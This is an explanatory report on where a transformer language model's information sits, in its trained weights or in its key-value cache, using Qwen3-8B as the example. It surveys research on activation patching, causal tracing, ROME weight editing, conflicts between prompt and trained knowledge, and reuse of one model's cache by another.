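# Where a language model's next output is stored: the key-value cache and the parameter weights

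## What a model carries from one token to the next

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next piece. Chat assistants and coding tools run this network in a loop. Each time, the network computes the probabilities, a simple rule picks one piece, and the program adds that piece to the text. Almost all current models are transformers, networks in which the computation at each point in the text can use results from earlier points through an operation called attention.

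That computation uses two sets of numbers, the weights and the key-value cache. Training fixes the weights, also known as parameters, and they stay the same for every prompt and every step. The cache starts empty with each new text and fills with intermediate results as the network processes the text, so that later steps can reuse them. Questions about where a model keeps a fact, or whether a word was present inside the network before it appeared on the screen, concern these two stores and the rule that picks each token.

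This report uses Qwen3-8B as its worked example throughout. Qwen, the model-building team at Alibaba, puts the model's size at 8.2 billion parameters. Its files are public, and researchers have run several of the experiments below on it.

### One step of generation

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, according to Qwen's configuration file for the model. For each token, the program looks up one row of a table in the weights, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The residual stream at that token's position starts as this vector, and each layer of the network adds its output to it. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and each contains an attention part followed by a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

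Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out the arithmetic of one such step. Let $h_p$ be the residual stream at position $p$ as it enters a layer, and let $n(\cdot)$ rescale a vector to a standard size. The attention part computes three vectors from it:

$$q_p = R_p W_Q\, n(h_p), \qquad k_p = R_p W_K\, n(h_p), \qquad v_p = W_V\, n(h_p)$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The matrices $W$ belong to the weights, and $R_p$ is a rotation that depends only on the position number, so that the match between a query and a key reflects how far apart the two tokens stand. The layer then compares the query at position $p$ with the keys at every position $j$ up to and including $p$, turns the matches into shares that sum to one, and adds up the values in those shares:

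$$a_{pj} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_p \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_p = \sum_{j \le p} a_{pj}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vector. The key therefore determines how much of position $j$'s value a later position receives. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. In Qwen3-8B, 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads, each 128 numbers wide. The layer adds the heads' combined result to the residual stream. The MLP then processes each position separately and adds its own output.

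After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream at the latest position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z_i$, and they become probabilities through

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the operator chooses. Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest probability, which is what people mean by temperature 0. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after dropping the unlikely ones.

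The log-odds margin, $\log p_a - \log p_b$, is a convenient measure of the gap between two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$. At temperature 1 it equals the logit difference $z_a - z_b$, because the softmax denominator cancels. The margin is measured in nats. A margin of 0 is a tie, 0.7 nats means odds of about two to one, and 3 nats means about twenty to one. The margin shows shifts toward either token even when the top token stays the same.

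### What the next step receives

Machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka uses the prompt "Time flies" to explain what a model carries from one token to the next. In the first phase, prefill, the network processes both tokens together and stores their keys and values at every layer. The last position yields the logits for the third token. If the rule picks "fast", the program next feeds in only that token and the cache. This begins the decoding phase, in which the model processes one token at a time. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for "fast", compares the query with the stored keys and the new one, and adds the new key and value to the cache. The example code in *Caching*, a guide to Hugging Face's Transformers library, works the same way. After each pass, the loop feeds back the chosen token and the cache, but nothing else that the network computed.

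Most of what the network works out at a position thus disappears. For Qwen3-8B the account runs as follows.

| Computed at one position | How many numbers | What later steps can get of it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4,096 per layer | Nothing directly |
| Keys and values | 2,048 per layer | All of them, from the cache |
| Residual stream | 4,096 at the entry to each layer | What the keys and values preserve |
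| Inner activations of the MLP | 12,288 per layer | What reaches the keys and values of later layers |
| Logits | 151,936 | The one token that the rule picks |

An activation is any number the network computes while processing a token. Every row of the table consists of activations, but only one row enters the cache, so information found in an activation may not reach later tokens. At each layer of Qwen3-8B, the keys and values together have half as many numbers as the residual stream they are computed from, and a feature of the stream that the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ both cancel out does not pass to later tokens at that layer.

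Later steps cannot read the last layer's output directly. That layer's keys and values are computed from the vector that enters it, so whatever its attention and MLP add afterwards affects the logits and can reach later steps only through the chosen token. *AnchorKV* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that discards caches and rebuilds them, and notes that the system never needs the last layer's output. If the logits put two words almost level, the next step receives the chosen word but not the logits. The keys and values at that position may still hold traces of how close the two words were, because they come from the same pass that produced the logits. They hold no trace of the random draw, which takes place after the network has finished with that position.

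### Two functions of the same two things

Let $W$ stand for the weights and $x_1, \dots, x_t$ for the tokens so far. The probabilities for the next token are a function of these two, and so is the cache:

$$p(x_{t+1}) = f(W;\, x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad C_t = g(W;\, x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

"Text" here covers every token that goes into the network, including an operator's hidden instructions, the markers a chat program puts around each message, and any reasoning the user does not see.

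Later tokens do not change $C_t$. Pustovit (2026) proves this in *Knowledge Packs* by induction over the layers. Suppose more text follows the first $T$ tokens. The vector entering the first layer at each position depends only on the token there, so the later text does not change the vectors at positions 1 to $T$. Now suppose the vectors entering some layer at these positions are the same with and without the later text. The keys and values are computed from those vectors and their position numbers, so they are also the same. Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, and the MLP uses only its own position, so the vectors passed to the next layer are the same too. The argument repeats through the last layer.

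The proof requires that position encodings depend only on a token's place in the sequence and that no token attends to later ones, so it fails for networks with bidirectional attention. Cache entries still depend on the tokens before them. When Pustovit built caches for two packs of facts separately, both starting at position 0, and joined them, accuracy on a set of questions fell from 84.0% to 78.0%. Accuracy was 84.5% when he processed the second pack with the first already in the cache.

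Experimental results are consistent with the proof. Pustovit gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B the same paragraphs both as prompt text and as a precomputed cache, and got the same output on all 700 questions. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with each of six small models, once with a cache and once by reprocessing the entire text at every step. The two outputs matched token for token for all six models, and the uncached runs took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. Li and colleagues deleted the caches of 12 models from six families and rebuilt them on three kinds of hardware, and every key and value matched the original to the last bit.

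Qasim and colleagues conclude from this that the cache is "entirely redundant". It does hold no extra information, since anyone who knows the weights and the text can work it out, but keeping it saves computation. A single projection turns a saved residual vector into the keys and values of the layer at which it was saved, but those of deeper layers take more computation. Li and colleagues calculate that restoring the whole cache of a 24-layer model from one vector per token requires running 23 layers again over the entire text, or 276 layer runs if the program starts afresh for each layer. If the saved vector is the one that enters the first layer, it is just the token's row in the embedding table, so keeping it amounts to keeping the text.

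So a cache holds results, much as a completed crossword does. The clues and a dictionary may determine every letter, but someone with only the clues still has to solve the puzzle. If an answer is in the cache, the network has already computed it, using only facts supplied by the weights and the text.

Two runs with the same weights and the same text have the same cache, so the cache cannot hold a hidden choice that differs between them. Games in which a model outputs the statement that it has picked a secret number are therefore a revealing test of claims about hidden choices.

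### "Where is it stored" needs a comparison

Suppose someone asks Qwen3-8B, "What is the capital of Australia? Think briefly, then answer", and it writes, "Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra." (This exchange is invented, and the rest of the section uses it as an example.) Both functions above need the weights and the text to produce an answer, so we can say whether "Canberra" is stored in the weights or in the cache only after we specify what to compare this run with.

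A single word in a model's answer can depend on the earlier text, the weights and random sampling. Changing "Australia" to "France" in the question changes the same model's answer to "Paris". That difference comes from the text and reaches the final word through the cache. Asking the original question of a model whose training data never mentioned Canberra would probably change the answer too, because the weights differ. If the same model answers the same question a hundred times and four runs end in "Sydney", those four differ from the rest because of the random picks and then the text that those picks produced.

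Pustovit's results provide a real example of the first comparison. On 500 questions that require combining facts from several articles, Qwen3-8B answered 28.4% correctly with no articles and 65.2% with the relevant paragraphs in its cache. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the gain of 36.8 percentage points came from the text. In a third condition, the cache held the same paragraphs but lacked the markers of the model's chat format, and the score was 59.2%. The six-point drop came from a few missing formatting tokens, but a careless experimenter could have attributed it to the difference between prompt and cache. Pustovit recommends checking that the two token sequences are identical byte for byte before drawing any conclusion.

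A fourth comparison, using the same cache with different weights, is rarely possible because a cache is usable only by the network that produced it. A Llama cache, for example, will not load into Qwen. But Glenn K. Lockwood's notes list one Microsoft Research project, DroidSpeak, that shares caches among fine-tuned variants of a single model.

### How large the two stores are

For each token, the cache of Qwen3-8B grows by one key and one value per key-value head in each layer. That makes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 147,456 bytes, or 144 KiB, which is also Raschka's figure.

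Identifying a token among 151,936 possibilities takes at most $\log_2 151{,}936 \approx 17.2$ bits. The cache therefore uses roughly 68,000 times as much space for each token as is needed to identify it, and all the numbers stored there can be computed from the weights and the text.

The weight files on Qwen's download page for the model total 16.4 GB. The cache reaches that size at about 111,000 tokens. In its standard configuration, the model handles 32,768 tokens, which take up 4.8 GB of cache, a little under a third of the size of the weights. Stretching the position encoding raises the limit to 131,072 tokens. At that length, the cache is larger than the weights, at 19.3 GB, though the text itself would fit into 282 kB.

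A server can use one copy of the weights for all its users, as Raschka notes, while every conversation needs its own cache. These memory figures matter to engineers, but they are little help in judging which store contributes more to a given answer, because a byte count measures the space set aside, not how much the output depends on what is stored there.

### Where the rule breaks

The weights and text determine the cache only if nobody interferes and the arithmetic comes out the same each time, and either condition can fail.

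Researchers also edit the cache deliberately. Pustovit computed caches for careful and sloppy code examples, took the difference between their values, and added a multiple of it to the cached values of an unrelated prompt. With the best multiple, Qwen3-8B's score on a nine-point scale for defensive programming rose from 0.60 to 1.93. At one and a half times that multiple, only 20% of its outputs were still valid code. He argues that no text would produce such a cache. If so, the text no longer accounts for the output, and any explanation has to include the edit as a third cause, alongside the text and the weights.

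The second failure comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can come out slightly differently when the order of the additions changes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts when asked about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 wrote "New York City". The responses differed because the number of other requests the server was handling at the same moment changed how it grouped its additions. With replacement routines that add in a fixed order, all 1,000 responses were the same, but generation was slower.

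Using a cache can itself alter the order of additions. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compares three models' output on school mathematics problems with and without a cache, in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. No tokens differed in 32-bit arithmetic. Some did in 16-bit arithmetic, and the paper attributes the early differences to cases where two candidate tokens were almost equally likely, so a tiny error was enough to change which one was chosen. The 16-bit results are less reliable than the 32-bit result, and the size of the 16-bit effect is unclear. The average divergence between the cached and uncached probability distributions is more than 10 in one set of results and about 0.11 in another. The paper's main claim, that cached and uncached texts differed in every 16-bit run, is also hard to reconcile with the exact matches that Pustovit and Qasim and colleagues obtained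 in 16-bit formats.

In a test at temperature 0, a single changed token may be due to rounding, particularly where the log-odds margin is small. Repeating the unmodified run several times under the same server conditions shows how often rounding changes a token. After one token changes, later tokens may also differ because the model is continuing a different text.

Some newer models also keep a different kind of store, a fixed-size block of numbers that a layer overwrites at each token. In Qwen3.8 27B, three of every four layers work this way (Qwen lists them as Gated DeltaNet), and the fourth uses attention. In the model that mlx.void.app's *KV cache & hybrid attention* takes as its example, the block has 16 × 128 × 128, or 262,144, numbers per layer. This state is still a function of the weights and the text. But it has no separate entry for each token, and later text changes it, so the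 induction above doesn't apply to those layers, and neither does any test that examines one position's entry. Some attention layers differ less from the standard cache, keeping only a window of recent tokens, as 29 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3-4B do. When Qasim and colleagues recomputed that model's keys and values without respecting the window, its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give.

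### Four ways for a word to be "already there"

In the earlier question about Australia, the model has processed the prompt but written nothing yet. People who disagree about whether "Canberra" is already there at this point often mean different things by "already there".

An output is *determined* if the weights, the text and the token-picking rule together allow only one possible output. Under greedy decoding with exact arithmetic, every word of the reply, including "Canberra", is determined before the first word is generated. The same would be true of the thousandth word of a long essay. A word can be determined in this sense before anything inside the network represents it. Under ordinary sampling, the word is not determined unless the seed of the random number generator counts as part of the rule.

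An output is *encoded* in an internal state if a specified method can read it from that state. The usual method is a probe, a small model trained to predict something from activations. The researcher runs the network on many questions about capitals, records the residual stream at one layer and one position (say, the question mark), and labels each recording with the city that the network later outputs. The probe is trained on some of the recordings and tested on the rest. Accurate predictions suggest that the city is encoded at that layer and position, but a probe trained on examples about Australia may have learned to match that country with Canberra. It would then be reading only the country from the activations and supplying the capital itself. Testing the probe on countries absent from its training data makes this less likely, and comparing it with a second probe that receives only the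 words of the question helps detect it. Even if the probe passes both tests, the network may not use the information that the probe found.

An encoding is *used* if altering it changes the output. Here the standard tool is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal value from one run, the donor, into another, the recipient, and lets the recipient continue. Take "What is the capital of Australia?" as donor and the same question about France as recipient, and measure the margin $m$ of "Canberra" over "Paris". The share of the difference that the copied value carries across is

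$$r = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

If the margin is −8 nats in the recipient and +8 in the donor, and the patch brings it to +4, then $r$ is 12/16, or 0.75. Patching in a value from an unrelated run serves as a control, since any disturbance may shift the margin somewhat. A planned rhyme can be tested the same way, by changing the encoded word and checking whether the line changes.

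What researchers can learn from a patch depends on how much it replaces. Qasim and colleagues took the whole residual stream from the Australian question and copied it into a run that had been asked what language people speak in France. The model, SmolLM2-135M, answered "Canberra" whichever of its 30 layers they patched, with exactly the same probabilities as in the Australian run. This confirms that no information travels outside the residual stream, but the result was almost certain in advance, and it doesn't show which positions or layers matter. To locate information, researchers have to patch only part of the stream. If a patch fails, it rules out only the places that were patched. Chodavarapu and Xu copied the residual stream of a single decoding step from their cached runs into their uncached ones, which removed less than 1% of the difference in the median case. They concluded that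 the difference is in the cache rather than the residual stream. But the cache is itself a projection of the residual stream at earlier positions, so the two are not alternative locations, and the result rules out only the step they patched.

Finally, a model is *committed* to an answer from the point at which its probabilities favour that answer by at least a stated margin and continue to do so until the answer appears. To measure this, a researcher can stop the reply after each word, add "The capital is", and record the margin of "Canberra" over "Sydney". Suppose the margin is 0.7 nats before the reply begins, falls to 0.2 after "Sydney is the largest city", then rises to 4 at "but" and stays there. The model is committed from "but" if the threshold is 3 nats, but from the start if it is 0.1, so a claim about commitment means little without a stated threshold.

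An answer can be determined without the model being committed to it, and the reverse is also possible. Under greedy decoding, the answer was determined before the reply began, although the model's probabilities did not show commitment to it until "but". Under sampling at temperature 1, a margin of 4 nats makes "Canberra" about 55 times as likely as "Sydney", so a model committed to one answer can still occasionally write the other.

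## Separating what the weights supply from what the context supplies

To find out what the weights and the text each contributed to an answer, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other the same. One way is to edit the weights and run the same prompt again. Another is to write a prompt that contradicts a trained fact and see which answer the model outputs. A third is to fill the cache with one version of a model and decode with another. The results of all three are easy to misread, mainly because trained facts enter the cache during prefill.

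### How a trained fact gets into the cache

The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" does not contain the word "Paris", so the weights must supply the city. On the usual account, the lookup happens at the last token of the name, "Tower". Attention gathers the earlier parts of the name there, and the MLPs at that position then work as lookup tables. An MLP's inner activations depend on the name, and the down-projection matrix turns them into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. This vector can carry facts about the tower, including its city. Later layers compute their keys and values at "Tower" from the updated residual stream, so the facts are in the cache before decoding begins. At the final token, "in", attention reads those values and the logit for "Paris" rises.

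The evidence for the lookup comes from causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with a prompt that asks for the city of the Space Needle. On the intact prompt, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the name lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then runs the noised prompt again, but at one token $t$ and layer $\ell$ overwrites the state with $v_{t,\ell}$, the state from the intact run. With $s$ for the subject, $r$ for the relation and $o$ for the true answer, the recovery is

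$$\text{tracing effect} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

Dividing the amount recovered by the drop from 0.923 to 0.001 gives the share of the drop that the restored state reverses. Experimenters usually restore several neighbouring layers at once (ten in this illustration), so a peak marks a band of layers rather than a single one.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the procedure on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and adds a step to separate the effects of the MLPs and the attention modules. While restoring the clean state, the experimenters kept either all the MLPs or all the attention modules for the last subject token at their noised values. The two versions differed most in layers 3 to 10, which fits the view that the MLPs do the lookup there.

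The second half of the route, from "Tower" to "in", has less direct support. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream after every layer, here at the last position. In all four model families tested, the gap between a trained capital and a false one appeared only in the second half of the network. That timing fits a late transfer. Attention is also the only part of the architecture that can move information from "Tower" to "in". But the timing alone does not rule out that attention moves only the name and the MLPs at "in" then look up the city.

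Later text does not change earlier cache entries, so the entries at "Tower" are the same when the prompt continues "was designed by". The weights can therefore add only a set of associations at that token, and later positions select from them. Finding "Paris" in the cache there doesn't mean that the prompt supplied it, because that fact came from the weights.

### Editing the weights and keeping the prompt

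Causal tracing leaves the weights alone. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from the same 2022 paper, changes them. Its inputs are a subject, a relation and a false answer, for example "Rome" as the city of the Eiffel Tower. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the algebra. Let $W$ be the down-projection in a chosen layer, and let $k_*$ be its input at the last subject token. Gradient descent finds a vector $v_*$ that makes the model output "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output. ROME then adds to $W$ a matrix $\Delta = u w^\top$, one column vector times one row vector. If $u = v_* - Wk_*$ and $w$ satisfies $w^\top k_* = 1$, then

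$$(W + \Delta)k_* = Wk_* + u\,(w^\top k_*) = v_*$$

For any other input $k$, the output shifts by $(w^\top k)\,u$. The edit therefore leaves outputs for other subjects almost unchanged only if $w$ is nearly perpendicular to their inputs, and ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to choose such a $w$. In Qwen3-8B, such an edit would change up to 50 million entries of one matrix, but the 16,384 numbers in $u$ and $w$ would fully describe it.

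An experimenter who runs this test chooses the fact, the token and the layer, then measures three things: whether the new answer appears on the original prompt, whether it still appears when the wording changes but the subject doesn't, and whether it stays absent for neighbouring subjects. For example, an edit that moves Paris to another country should leave Marseille in France. Checking only the original prompt is a serious mistake. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to give new answers, it gave them every time but then got nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbours wrong. Training had taught the model to output the new word even for subjects it didn't apply to.

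Meng and colleagues reported that ROME edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best to new wordings in the middle layers. They took this as confirmation that causal tracing had found where the facts are stored. If it had, an edit should succeed best at the layers where tracing located that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, running causal tracing on each and applying ROME at nine layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the standard choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

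The two papers disagree partly because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. For many individual facts, the tracing effect peaks in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, where edits are usually made. Yet ROME raised the probability of the new answer by at least 96% of the possible amount at every layer tested except the last. One plausible reason is that an edit can add enough support for "Rome" at one layer to outweigh what the other layers contribute towards "Paris", without having to remove anything.

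Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the task that resemble tracing more closely, including one in which the subject stays noised and the edit has to restore the true answer. Tracing did predict success in that version, but the choice of layer predicted it far better. A successful edit therefore shows that changing those weights is sufficient to change the output, but it is little evidence of where the original fact was stored. A useful control is to make the same edit at layers that tracing does not identify as important. If those edits also succeed, success at the layer that tracing identified is no evidence of location.

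*Circuit-Diff* still uses averaged causal tracing to choose its layers, and it edits only one fact per model because its tool for reading the MLPs degrades sharply as edits accumulate. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the column-times-row form of a ROME update to identify the edited layer. Neither of these more recent papers shows the link between tracing and editing that Hase and colleagues looked for and did not find.

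### Setting the prompt against the weights

Experimenters can separate the two sources by giving the model a context that contradicts what it learned in training. They first ask questions with no context and keep the facts that the model gets right. They then put a false version of a fact in the prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and ask again. The log-odds margin of "Warsaw" over "London" shows which source prevails and by how much. If a model's probabilities are not public, experimenters have to count the answers that match each source instead.

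Fouilhé and colleagues ran this design on 31 models with 47,299 prompts about capitals, and more briefly on five other kinds of fact. On average, the models gave the trained answer 30% of the time for capitals, 58% for official languages and 7% for company headquarters. Larger models gave it more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 over all the facts. The later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3.

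GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not say who wrote the test's books, even without a false statement in the prompt. Their low rates therefore do not reflect a preference for the prompt, since they had no trained answer that could conflict with it. The question has to be asked without context first to check whether a model has a trained answer.

The prompt's wording affects the rate of trained answers as much as the choice of model does, so a rate measured with a single template doesn't reflect the model alone. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a question-and-answer format with a sentence beginning "Of course" changed the rate of trained answers by 95 points, according to the paper's results (its abstract gives the largest change as 80). Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from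 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but lowered it by as much as 38.8 points in some Ministral models.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared prompt designs on five commercial and open models, using questions about films, books and similar subjects. The table gives the share of replies that repeated the false answer. The middle columns cover the 150 best-known subjects, and the last column covers 100 subjects ranging from obscure to famous.

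| Model | False sentence, then question | Same, after the model's own answer | Instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When the instruction was to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. Under the opposite instruction, with the same weights and the same false sentence, Claude's rate of false answers fell from 100% to 7.6%. So a model that repeats a false document has not lost the trained fact. The instruction is also text in the prompt, so one part of the prompt can change how much the output depends on another part.

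The middle condition is harder to interpret. The model's earlier answer is now in the conversation, so the prompt contains both candidate answers and the test no longer compares only the text with the weights. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies in this condition gave neither answer, so its 43.4% doesn't mean it kept the trained answer in the other 56.6%. Without any document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the "conflicts" set a false statement against an answer that was already wrong.

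Several groups have looked inside the network for parts that favour either the weights or the context. Jin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that some attention heads promote trained facts and others promote the context. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this on a Gemma model by setting the output of one component at a time to zero. They identified the four heads with the largest effect on the context's answer when the prompt had a single false sentence. When a fluent false paragraph replaced that sentence, two of the four had the opposite effect. Removing more heads together also did not always have a larger effect. With the paragraph in the prompt, removing the three most effective heads raised the probability of the trained answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14.

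Whole layers behaved much the same way. Across three kinds of prompt (no conflict, a false sentence and a false paragraph), removing the attention module consistently helped the trained answer in only 6 of 26 layers, and removing the MLP did so in one. In models that also process images, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) finds a broad division in which attention favours the picture and MLPs favour trained knowledge. That division may well hold on average, but we can safely call a particular head a "context head" only for the kind of prompt on which it was measured.

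### Filling the cache with one model and decoding with another

Two variants of a model, A and B, can swap caches so that the text stays the same and only the weights processing each part of it change. Each variant prefills the same documents and then decodes from both caches, which makes four combinations. Comparing the outputs that one decoder produces from A's cache and from B's cache isolates the effect of the prefill weights. The variants need the same tokenizer, architecture and position encodings. A control run, in which B saves and reloads its own cache, shows whether the transfer itself degrades the output.

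*Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) measured three of the four combinations for four pairs of models. The prompt contained a long list of records, each pairing a key with a value, and a question asking for one of the values. The newer model always processed the question with its own weights, so only the list and the instructions came from the older model's cache. The figures below are for lists of about 32,000 tokens. The last column shows the share of the newer model's correct answers that became wrong when it used the older model's cache.

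| Older and newer model | Newer alone | Older alone | Older cache, newer decoder | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Flash-1017 | 97.9% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Flash-0731 | 25.5% | 55.7% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct-2507 | 55.2% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 78.3% |

Overall accuracy can hide losses. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the crossed run did better than the newer model alone because the older cache corrected 24 errors, but it also made 13 of 49 correct answers wrong. The older Qwen model's score of zero is also misleading, because its reasoning text ran past the eight-token limit before it reached an answer. Its cache did contain the information, since at 512 tokens the newer model retrieved 80.2% of the values from it.

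DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a decoder with no assistant training, usually repeats the question and scored 0% from its own cache. With the cache of the assistant-trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 91.15% on lists of about 2,000 tokens. Base's weights and the prompt were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the weights that did the prefill, and the cache must have carried some effect of that model's assistant training. But the cached text included both the list and the instruction to return only the value, so the experiment doesn't show whether the records became easier to read or the instruction became easier to follow.

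Failure with another model's cache is harder to interpret than success, because the cache may lack the needed information or the model may be unable to use it. In *DroidSpeak*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight pairs of related models and found large losses when one model reused the other's whole cache, often more than half the score on a test of multi-step questions. In *PrefillShare*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse in school mathematics as they gave a fine-tuned decoder more of the base model's cache. They then trained the decoder to use that cache, leaving the prefill weights frozen, and accuracy reached 71.4%, against 71.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 25.9% for the base model. The base cache had therefore held enough information about each problem, but the earlier decoder could not use it.

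*SUN* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a fine-tuned model fills the cache and the frozen base model decodes from it. This also fails when the two models haven't been adapted to each other, but training only the prefill weights for this purpose restores performance to about the level of full fine-tuning. Training can therefore put the skill for a task in either the weights that fill the cache or the weights that decode from it, so showing that one set can hold the skill doesn't show that the skill was there in the original model. *BridgeKV* (2026) pairs a large model with a smaller related one that has a different number of layers and represents text differently, so it trains a separate module to translate the large model's cache before the smaller model decodes from it.

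The choice of task and measure also affects what a crossing can detect. Tao and colleagues measured how much the newer DeepSeek model's next-token probabilities differed between the two caches, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100. The difference grew from 2.87 at 512 tokens to 30.62 at 32,000 for retrieval, but stayed between 3.04 and 3.64 for ordinary web text, perhaps because nearby words narrow down what comes next. A crossing on such text can show little effect just because the output hardly depends on the older part of the cache.

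The first token can be just as misleading. On one set of questions, 24% of the replies began with the same token under both caches and diverged later. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 76.2% when it was given the cache of its base variant, even though the first tokens were identical. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.9% when it was given the cache of an earlier version.

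Layer-by-layer tests narrow down where a mismatch does damage. Liu and colleagues replaced the cache of one layer at a time and found that only about 11% of layers caused a large drop. But the damage can begin before the layer being tested. At layer 37 of the newer DeepSeek model, Tao and colleagues swapped in either the older cache or the hidden state from the layers below. Swapping the cache alone produced a relative error of 0.019 in the attention output, while swapping the incoming state produced an error of 0.473. In four cases where crossing had broken a correct answer, restoring the caches of layers 36 to 42 repaired one, while restoring the attention outputs of those layers repaired all four. The fault was already in the stream when it reached layer 36, so a failed repair at late layers doesn't rule out a fault elsewhere in the cache.

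These crossings tested retrieval, question answering, mathematics and coding. The answers in the retrieval task came from the prompt, so that task didn't test recall of trained facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. To test that, an experimenter could use ROME to edit one copy of a model to place the tower in Rome, have that copy prefill "The Eiffel Tower", and have the unedited model process "is in". If the reply were "Rome", the edited association must have travelled through the cache. If it were "Paris", the unedited weights might have looked up the city again at a later token, or the edited cache entries might have been too weak to change the answer. The reverse crossing, with the unedited copy doing the prefill, would help distinguish these cases.

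### Bits in the weights and bytes in the cache

The tests above concern single outputs. Two studies estimated the total information that weights can hold by training models on data whose information content was known exactly. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) used invented biographies with random attributes, such as birthplaces and employers, and counted the bits of those facts that a model could reproduce. The result was about 2 bits per parameter, given enough repetition in training. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) used random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured how far training let a model compress them. The total stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The estimates differ partly because the first counts facts that a model can retrieve, while the second counts raw sequences.

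If these rates held for Qwen3-8B, its weights could store between 2.1 and 3.7 GB of information, less than the 4.8 GB its cache takes up at 32,768 tokens. But the capacity estimates measure recoverable information, while the cache figure measures memory reserved for numbers that the network computed from the text and the weights. Those numbers include whatever the weights add about Paris each time the text mentions the Eiffel Tower. The comparison therefore doesn't show that one long prompt holds more information than the model learned in training.

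## Putting the same information in the weights or in the cache

Most people put a document's text in the prompt when they want a model to answer questions about it, and prefill turns that text into cache entries. An engineer can also train a much smaller cache to replace the text, or change the weights so that the model can answer without the text in its prompt. If two of these set-ups give the same answers, it is impossible to tell from the answers alone which store held the information. The methods differ in how closely their answers match and in the resources they need.

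### The context as a change of weights

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or a fact from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any one token, a small change to the weights would have exactly the same effect as the prompt.

Take a single layer and ignore the residual connection for now. Let $a$ be the attention part's output at the current token without the context, $a_C$ its output with the context, and $\delta = a_C - a$. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$. To reproduce the context's effect without the context, we need a change $M$ such that $(W + M)a = Wa_C$, which means $Ma = W\delta$. One solution is

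$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{a^\top a}$$

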